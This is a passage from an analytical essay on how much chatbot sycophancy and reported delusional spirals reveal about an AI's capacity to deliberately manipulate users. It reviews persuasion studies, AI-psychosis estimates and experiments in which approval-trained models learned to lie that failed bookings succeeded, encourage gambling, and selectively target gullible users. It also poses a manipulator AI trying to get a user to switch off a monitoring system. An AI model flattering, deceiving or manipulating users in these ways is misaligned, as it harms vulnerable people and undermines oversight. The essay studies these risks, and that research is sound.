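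The example also assumes that the engineer has a view to defend. Suppose the AI only wants her to install one software package instead of another, and she has no preference and asked for the recommendation. By Sperber and colleagues' account, she should accept the advice of a source that seems to know more than she does. *Book Review*, a critical review of Mercier's book, makes a similar point about shopping. Mercier says that it isn't gullible to let a shelf position or an appealing advertisement decide between nearly identical products. The reviewer agrees, but adds that this still leaves openings for manipulation. Someone else may care a great deal about a choice that hardly matters to the person making it.

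Vigilance can also fail on subjects that people care about intensely. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a community of believers who don't welcome dissenters, and suggests that people in such circumstances seem to have replaced their usual vigilance with a kind of recklessness. Boyer was not writing about chatbots, but someone who spends weeks talking mainly to a chatbot that always agrees also hears very little dissent.

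### The LessWrong review

The fullest attempt to apply this kind of research to AI is a review of the evidence on manipulation by bots, published on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Its author concludes that AI systems are unlikely to pose a serious threat at present by persuading individuals to do drastic things, and that neither a misaligned AI nor a malicious person could easily rely on such persuasion.

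The argument rests mostly on research on human persuaders. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone makes a small request to prepare the way for a larger one. Its average correlation with compliance is only about 0.15 to 0.17, and in one meta-analysis nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite one. In tests on 34,000 people, 49 political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The author found little sign that unusually manipulative people are unusually intelligent or do better at work, and thinks bots mostly use the same old tactics faster and more consistently.

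After publication, the author added a Google DeepMind experiment with more than 10,000 participants. Some talked to a model given the goal of persuading them, and others to a model also instructed to use manipulative tactics. The second model used about 3.4 times as many manipulative cues, but there was no significant difference in what participants later believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. These results are some of the best support for the resistance argument. But both models had the goal of persuading, so the comparison measures the effect of adding crude tactics, not of having that goal.

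The review's verdict is reasonable for a single conversation that asks a typical person to do something drastic, but it is less convincing as a general claim about how hard people are to influence. One problem is that it measures effects in a way that can make them look small. It describes low-balling, in which someone gets agreement to a deal and then makes the terms worse, as explaining about 2% of the variation in compliance. But it also gives an odds ratio of 2.47 for the technique. If 20% of people would otherwise have agreed, low-balling would raise that to about 38%, nearly doubling the rate of agreement.

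The review also includes some large effects. In experiments where a group unanimously gives a wrong answer, about a third of responses go along with it, and 43.6% of participants in versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments obeyed to the end. Those experiments used real groups and an experimenter in authority, and it isn't clear that a chatbot could exert the same pressure. But they show that people's resistance depends heavily on the situation.

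Direct evidence on AI now also counts against the claim that one-off persuasion is weak. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that conversations with GPT-4o could increase belief in conspiracy theories. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect, but conversation alone had still moved people toward falsehoods. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), a survey of research on deceptive and persuasive models, is closer to the LessWrong verdict and concludes that models are already roughly as persuasive as untrained people. That estimate looks too low given the later experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded well-prepared human experts.

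The verdict also leaves out long conversations like the one with Allan Brooks that started the debate. The LessWrong author thinks the greater danger is dependency that builds over weeks or months of use. The author also found no research on whether friends or family can talk someone out of a belief that a chatbot keeps reinforcing. Someone could accept all the review's claims about one-off persuasion and still think a chatbot with a covert goal and a long relationship with its user would be dangerous.

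### Flattery can backfire too

Harmless-looking agreement and suspicious manipulation also differ less than the resistance argument requires. Psychologists find that ingratiation, which includes flattery and other ways of making oneself liked, has the same weakness as other tactics. The LessWrong review cites Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies, in which ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more but did not reliably bring rewards. A 2003 meta-analysis of influence at work found that ingratiation was modestly associated with both being liked and getting what one wanted.

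Ingratiation works best when the target doesn't recognise it. In a 2025 study that the review describes, excessive flattery embarrassed supervisors, who then avoided the flatterer, while subtler flattery still worked. Bystanders who see someone flattering a superior may also shun the flatterer. A chatbot is less likely to face this reaction from bystanders because its conversations are usually private, but it can still flatter too much, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

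So mirroring and steering both risk detection, and differ in how likely it is and how much it costs. If q is the probability that the target notices an attempt, its overall chance of success is

P(O) = (1 − q)·u + q·v

where u is the chance of success if the target doesn't notice and v is the chance if they do. Suppose that flattery gets the outcome from 2 people in 100 and that a harder push gets it from 6 in 100 of those who don't notice. If noticing makes the push useless, it still does better than flattery unless more than two-thirds of people notice. If noticing only halves its success, to 3 in 100, the push does better even when everyone notices.

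The resistance argument succeeds only if people often notice manipulation and noticing it greatly reduces its effect. The forewarning studies suggest that noticing usually reduces the effect moderately, and more when the stakes are high. But participants in those studies had to sit through the message. A user who catches a chatbot manipulating them can close the window, warn other people and start to doubt its earlier advice, so an AI that depends on a long relationship could lose far more than one request if it is detected.

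## How much unintended flattery changes beliefs and actions

The more unintended flattery changes people's beliefs and actions, the more worrying the lower bound it sets on deliberate manipulation. Randomised experiments can measure how a conversation with a flattering chatbot affects ordinary users. But researchers can't ethically try to cause a delusional spiral, so the evidence on severe harm comes from chat logs, surveys, company data and medical records, which make it much harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

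### Personal disputes

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven leading models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of these cases on average.

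The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Their 2025 preprint covered two of these, with 1,604 participants. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the Reddit voters. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the sycophantic group's average rating minus the other group's.

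| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short conversation. The responses also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute: 75% of those who received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

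These effects remained when Cheng and colleagues took account of participants' age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The results make it unlikely that flattery affects only a vulnerable minority, but an average can rise by one point whether everyone changed a little or a quarter of people changed a lot.

The bigger difficulty is that the study compared flattery with criticism. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the other chatbot to be critical but polite. The difference between the groups therefore combines any increase in self-righteousness from flattery with any decrease from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

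A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either that chatbot or a sycophantic one. After one conversation, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both results can be right, but they suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the one-point gap.

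### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, others with a version told to question them, and others with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

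The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. In the third experiment, the researchers separated two sycophantic behaviors, praising the user's opinion and supplying facts that support it. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's views hardened, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, much as the resistance argument would predict.

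This hardening did not appear in every experiment. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a small OpenAI model. One version put accuracy first, one was mildly agreeable, one strongly agreeable, and one had no special instructions. The version people talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who talked to the one without special instructions, which again suggests that a chatbot's disagreement can account for some of the difference in these comparisons.

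A larger experiment, whose abstract is quoted on the website HumanProgress, found that AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leaning, even though the advice was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and offered more reasons for their leaning than against it. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this result. The experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The advice may have had this effect because even lopsided advice can contain an objection the person hadn't thought of.

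A sycophantic chatbot doesn't always push people further in the direction they already lean. The effect may depend on whether the chatbot leaves out the other side entirely, as a model told to validate someone tends to do, or only gives it less space.

### Three weeks of flattery

Effects might build up over many conversations. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, some talked about personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot, some with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and some with a challenging one. A fourth group had no chatbot.

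By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group.

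People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group, were just as intellectually humble, and were no more certain of their views. They also didn't rate themselves more highly against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after a single conversation. But the sycophantic group reported a stronger intention to act on the chatbot's advice.

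There was also little sign that the effects compounded over time. The shift toward asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted, and only the feeling of being understood grew from session to session. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, whereas ChatGPT can remember earlier chats. Outside the study, people also choose how long they talk to a chatbot, and many seem to want flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

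### Imitating an accident

In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic, which can make it more sycophantic than an ordinary chatbot. On a benchmark that tests whether a model goes along with a user's stated opinion, Naveed and Fain's ordinary model agreed 71.7% of the time and their strongly agreeable version 89.5%. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their live chat by checking that their sycophantic model endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial models did. A few experiments also test an unmodified chatbot, including one in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) on discovering a hidden rule.

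Still, the instructions didn't specify what anyone should believe, and a validating chatbot would push a supporter and an opponent of gun control in opposite directions. The experiments are therefore a fair test of untargeted influence, though they sometimes exaggerate it.

They are less informative about the cases that made the news. Nobody can safely extrapolate from eight turns of chat about a minor quarrel to Allan Brooks's 300 hours.

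### The chat logs of people who spiralled

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the long conversations of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found many of them through a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a Gemini model to check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

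By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, although another passage of the paper gives a figure above 80%. The category is broad and includes summarising what the user has just written. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and represented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. All 19 people came to treat the chatbot as sentient. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

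In the logs, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already devoted to the chatbot may have talked longer and more romantically.

The logs from the 19 cases are good evidence of how a chatbot takes part in a spiral. They can't show how much sycophancy contributed, and they reveal little about how often or why spirals begin, because the researchers chose the cases for their outcome. They left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Suppose that 75% of the chatbot messages sent to people who spiralled were sycophantic. If heavy users who stayed well received the same share, sycophancy alone would not explain why only some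 people spiralled. It might still be necessary, just as drinking is necessary for alcoholism but doesn't make everyone who drinks an alcoholic.

Several studies have since tested how newer models behave in similar conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots real conversation histories from 18 people who had spiralled, and found that they still show behaviours linked to delusional spirals. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a troubled user. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues simulated users from the posts of real Reddit users. The simulated users' language grew more delusional only when the original person had often written about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices.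 These studies can show whether chatbots are getting safer, but not what a chatbot does to a person's beliefs, because no person took part in the conversations they generated.

### Estimates of how common severe cases are

Collections of reports don't show how common harm from chatbots is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, 102 of them involving delusions, but nobody knows how many users those accounts represent.

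Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate the rate of AI psychosis in *In Search Of AI Psychosis* by asking his readers about people they knew. He didn't tell them the topic in advance, so that people with a story would not be more likely to answer. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases among themselves, their relatives, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that this made about 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 people, which gives about one case per 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

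To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that people can count their friends fairly accurately, but it doesn't show whether they can tell what made a friend delusional.

Alexander could classify 60 of the cases in more detail. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had some other major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had picked up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. In the remaining 6, the person had become fully psychotic and the respondent mentioned no risk factor. That is a tenth of the cases, so his strict estimate is 1 in 100,000 people a year. With only 6 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from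 about a third of that to about twice as much, even if every respondent judged correctly.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania (quoted in Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*). ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so the first figure comes to about 560,000 people a week. That number includes false alarms and people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT, and it misses people whose messages showed no signs of trouble.

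Moore and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship. This gives some idea of how many conversations touch on personal matters, but not how many do harm. It could also miss the start of a spiral, since Allan Brooks's conversation began with a question about pi.

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for clinicians' notes that mentioned AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone in the records. This is probably an undercount, since a clinician had to learn of the chatbot use and write it down.

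Of these 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment, so the 61% is not the share of healthy people in whom a chatbot caused psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3.

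Bergson and colleagues also suggest that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's 0.07%. This is unconvincing. The first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of ChatGPT users in a single week, so there is no reason to expect them to match, even if both are accurate.

### Cause and coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 3% lifetime risk of psychosis. If first episodes are spread evenly over 60 years, about 1 in 2,000 people has one each year. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 400,000 people a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would be using it as they became ill, and some would tell it about their delusions.

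The number of cases that chatbots cause is

N(p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of users, p₁ is their rate of psychosis, and p₀ is the rate the same people would have had without chatbots. A count of cases can at best reveal p₁. To find p₀, researchers would need a comparable group who didn't use chatbots, and none of these counts has one.

If the 3% of people who ever have a psychotic episode spend an average of one year of a 60-year adulthood in one (the one year is only a guess), 0.05% of adults would be in an episode in any given week with no chatbot involved. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is too close to this to show whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common, less common or neither.

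Alexander's strict estimate tries to avoid the problem by excluding everyone with a known risk factor. But some people with no known risk factors also become psychotic without a chatbot. His estimate is 1 in 100,000, compared with a rough background rate of 1 in 2,000. If chatbots caused all the cases in his estimate, first episodes would become about 2% more common, which national statistics could easily miss. So the lack of a visible rise in psychosis wouldn't show that chatbots are harmless.

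Another problem with the hospital data is that illness may lead people to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This could explain the high share of first episodes even if chatbots only worsened psychosis that had already begun. Most of the 28 cases also date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model's sycophancy may be to blame, but many more people were also using ChatGPT by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it once the press had covered such cases.

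Individual case histories can be more informative than the counts because they show the order of events. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no physical disorder. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians before entering hospital. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

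Østergaard takes this case, which is about as clean as a single case can be, as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often first appears in a person's twenties, and someone becoming manic may start using a chatbot more.

A stronger test is whether symptoms return when the person goes back to the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered with treatment. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, the belief returned three months later, after she had resumed her long conversations with the chatbot. But she had also just lost sleep while travelling and her psychiatrist had let her resume her ADHD medication, either of which could have contributed. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope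 chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, who treated her, now hope to learn more from patients' chat logs.

The lower-bound argument, however, requires only that the chatbot changed what the person believed or did, not that it caused the illness. A man who was going to become manic anyway might have spent the time on many other projects. If he wrote to politicians about tariffs because ChatGPT encouraged him, it influenced an action, whatever made him manic. Alexander suggests that such ideas often start with the user and grow as the chatbot repeats them in slightly stronger form, and the chat logs contain many exchanges that fit this description. It is also easier to judge from a transcript whether the chatbot shaped the content of a delusion than whether it caused the psychosis.

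### How firm the minimum is

For ordinary users, the evidence supports a real but modest lower bound on deliberate manipulation. In the live-chat experiment, which best compares sycophancy with critical advice, sycophancy made people feel more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the known effects are closer to 0.2 standard deviations, and studies have found no effect on several measures. A manipulator could expect roughly these effects from flattery, mainly when it wanted to move people further in a direction they already favoured. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that it should avoid flattery if it wanted someone to apologise.

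The minimum for severe harm is very likely above zero, but nobody can say by how much. The case histories and transcripts would be hard to explain if chatbots never made anyone's delusions worse or changed how anyone acted on them. Alexander's estimate of 1 in 100,000 can't serve as a lower bound because it is a best guess that could be too high or too low.

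## Whether the observed influence was aimed at anything

People who make the lower-bound argument often add that the chatbots weren't trying to influence anyone. That is true of particular beliefs, since nobody was trying to convince Allan Brooks that he had broken the encryption behind global payments. But developers had tried hard to make chatbots that people approve of. If winning approval and influencing people take much the same skills, the observed influence already includes a good part of what deliberate effort could add.

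Proponents of the argument also tend to infer, from the fact that some users came to believe something strange, that an AI could make a particular user adopt a belief it chose. How well the known cases support this inference depends partly on where the strange beliefs came from. The cases are weak evidence for it if the users supplied the beliefs themselves, and stronger evidence if chatbots pulled very different people in the same direction.

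### What training for approval can produce

OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded GPT-4o partly for thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effects of such a reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

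In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them their bookings had gone through. Google's Gemma 2 models developed similar behaviour when trained in the same way.

In a third setting, users were undecided about doing something risky, such as smoking for the first time. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. These users had no settled wish for the chatbot to mirror. Training for approval alone had taught it to steer people toward a particular action, because those who took that action gave better ratings. The researchers concede that this setup was unrealistic, so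 the result shows that such steering can emerge, not that it is common.

The model also learned which users to steer. In one version of the gambling-type conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it could also use cues unrelated to gullibility. When the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by colour preference faster than it had from the descriptions of gullibility.

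Williams and colleagues also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the rest. Half of the users in that test were susceptible. If fewer had been, the model would have had less incentive to risk behaving harmfully.

Attempts to block the behaviour sometimes changed its form instead. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

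This influence doesn't require a plan, since training makes any highly rated kind of reply more likely. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, some of that reasoning described manipulating users, usually for their supposed good. But the researchers doubted that it reflected how the model arrived at its answers, and they drew no firm conclusion about intent.

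So "it wasn't even trying" is misleading if it suggests that nothing was pushing the chatbot to influence people. How much a deliberate aim would add depends on how far it coincides with approval. Training for approval favours one reply, and a manipulator who wants outcome O would favour another:

y_approval = argmax_y r(y)

y_O = argmax_y P(O | y)

Here r(y) is the expected rating of reply y, and argmax_y gives the reply that maximizes the quantity. If O is that the user comes back tomorrow, the two replies will often be the same, and trying to achieve O would add little. If O is that the user switches off a monitoring system, the two replies will usually be quite different, so training for approval will have done almost nothing to find the best way of achieving O.

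Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their experiments therefore show what happens when a model learns to please someone in its next reply or two. Brooks's spiral lasted three weeks. These experiments did not train any model to plan over weeks, so approval training probably hasn't achieved most of the gains in influence that deliberate effort could bring.

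The experiments also used small models from 2024, and simulated users gave all the ratings. Real users might reward manipulation less often, but the 2% result suggests that a minority who do reward it could be enough for a model to learn it.

### Criticism in isolation, agreement in conversation

Approval training may also explain less of a long spiral than it seems to. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) reported tests with simulated users who made delusional claims, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and some on Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they criticised correctly when they saw them in isolation, so ignorance doesn't explain the agreement.

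Luthra then tried to make the criticism carry over by telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, by telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, or by having it assess its own conduct. Each approach produced explicit disagreement, but the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns, once the user resumed the original line. Saying that the user was a senior expert made no clear difference, and neither did removing the emotional content, though both of these results come from small samples on one model.

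Luthra suggests, but did not test, that the models were following their own earlier replies. A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far. If that conversation contains thirty replies that agree with the user, another agreeing reply is the natural continuation, and a single instruction to be honest has to outweigh all thirty.

Real chat logs fit this explanation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the 19 people whose spirals Moore's team had already studied to model what made each message more or less likely to endorse a delusion. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones took about two and a half turns to halve, so it had more time to build up.

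The table shows the average accumulated effect of earlier delusional messages on the log-odds that the next message would be delusional. The right-hand column gives each average as a change in the odds.

| Influence | Average effect | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.38 | 1.5 |
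| User on chatbot | 0.24 | 1.3 |

Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. They found that a model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse. But this is evidence about the order of messages, and something else could have caused both the user's messages and the chatbot's. A user who was becoming manic might have kept returning to the same subject, prompting one delusional message after another from the chatbot without its earlier replies causing the later ones.

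Other tests suggest that pleasing the user still plays a part. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a user who was wrong and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave way more often as conversations grew longer. When a model conceded, its written reasoning, where accessible, often still contained the correct position. Huang takes this as a sign that the model chooses to please the user. That may be too strong, since a model that was merely continuing a pattern of agreement could produce the same result. But emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving way, which is easier to explain if the model has learned to please people.

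A smaller result from Luthra supports the same conclusion. The models examined claims from another AI agent more critically than claims from a human. One would expect this if training on human ratings had made them more likely to agree with people. However, Luthra used only six such agents.

Developers can evidently train a chatbot to become more cautious, rather than more agreeable, as a conversation with a delusional user goes on. 404 Media describes tests in which the safer chatbots, including Claude and the newest GPT model, did this, while Grok and Gemini performed worst.

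The argument that "it wasn't even trying" regains some force if inertia from a model's own earlier replies keeps a spiral going. In that case, the chatbot wasn't looking for ways to deepen the delusion or using its ability to see that the claims were false. A manipulator could use that ability, for instance to work out which doubts the user would probably have next. Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 people's chat logs, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the problem was less "the evil AI" than a miscalibrated social sense built into the models.

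### Some user and this user

Suppose, for illustration, that flattery drastically changes the beliefs of 1 in 100,000 users. A chatbot with 800 million users would then affect 8,000 people this way, enough for years of news stories. The chance of it affecting a specific person of average susceptibility would be 0.001%.

A manipulator with a goal usually needs a particular belief as well. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the people whose beliefs change come to believe the thing that the manipulator wants. The chance that a given person comes to believe it is then

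P(affected) × P(belief | affected) = 1/100,000 × 1/50 = 1/5,000,000

What flattery alone would achieve depends on how particular the manipulator is:

| What the manipulator needs | What flattery alone would provide |
|---|---|
| Anyone to change drastically, in any direction | 8,000 people |
| Anyone to adopt one chosen belief | 160 people |
| One named person to change drastically, in any direction | A chance of 1 in 100,000 |
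| One named person to adopt one chosen belief | A chance of 1 in 5 million |

These figures are minimums, and a skilled manipulator might do much better. Someone who wants to found a cult might be very happy with any 160 converts, but a 1 in 5 million chance is of little use to someone who needs the cooperation of one particular bank clerk.

A named person may also be far from average. If the clerk is sleep-deprived, isolated and already fascinated by conspiracy theories, her chance might be a hundred times higher, but that is still only 1 in 50,000 for the chosen belief. An overall rate also doesn't show how susceptibility is distributed. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that everyone has the same tiny risk, or that 8,000 people are almost certain to succumb and everyone else is immune. In the second case, an AI that could find those 8,000 would be very effective if any of them would serve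 its purpose, but finding them wouldn't make a particular chosen person susceptible. The experiments by Williams and colleagues showed this kind of selective behaviour on a small scale.

### When the user supplies the belief

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested how a sycophantic chatbot affects which beliefs people choose. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence before the next round.

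The rule was that all three numbers were even. A participant might guess that the numbers had to go up by two. A chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might then offer 8-10-12, while one instructed to challenge them might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule, so the confirming chatbot could mislead people without lying.

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had roughly the same effect as the confirming version, although it had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Only 5.9% of the people who used it found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who used the confirming version and 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points among people who used the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences. The confidence comparison is somewhat less reliable because more people in the random group dropped out before giving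 a final rating, but the gap is very large.

Batista and Griffiths also worked out what happens to perfectly rational people who don't realise that the chatbot picks examples to suit their guess. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what a person has seen so far, and d₁ the chatbot's next example. If people make each guess as often as their evidence makes it probable, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

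Individuals grow more confident, but the average belief across the whole group doesn't move.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 people each think there is an 80% chance that the rule is "up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers". 80 of them tell the chatbot "up by two" and 20 tell it "any even numbers". Suppose also that a quarter of the sequences that fit "any even numbers" go up by two. The chatbot gives each person a sequence that fits their guess, so 85 people see one that goes up by two (all 80 who guessed that rule and 5 of the others). By Bayes' rule, these 85 should now be about 94% sure of "up by two". The other 15 see a sequence that rules it out. Average confidence in "up by two" is therefore still 80% (0.85 × 94%).

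If the chatbot had ignored the guesses and drawn its sequences from the true rule, average confidence in "up by two" would have fallen to about 24%. To make everyone believe in "up by two", it could have shown all 100 people sequences like 8-10-12, which would have raised average confidence to 94%. Sycophancy and manipulation would use the same kind of true but selective evidence here, but they differ in who picks the belief that the evidence supports.

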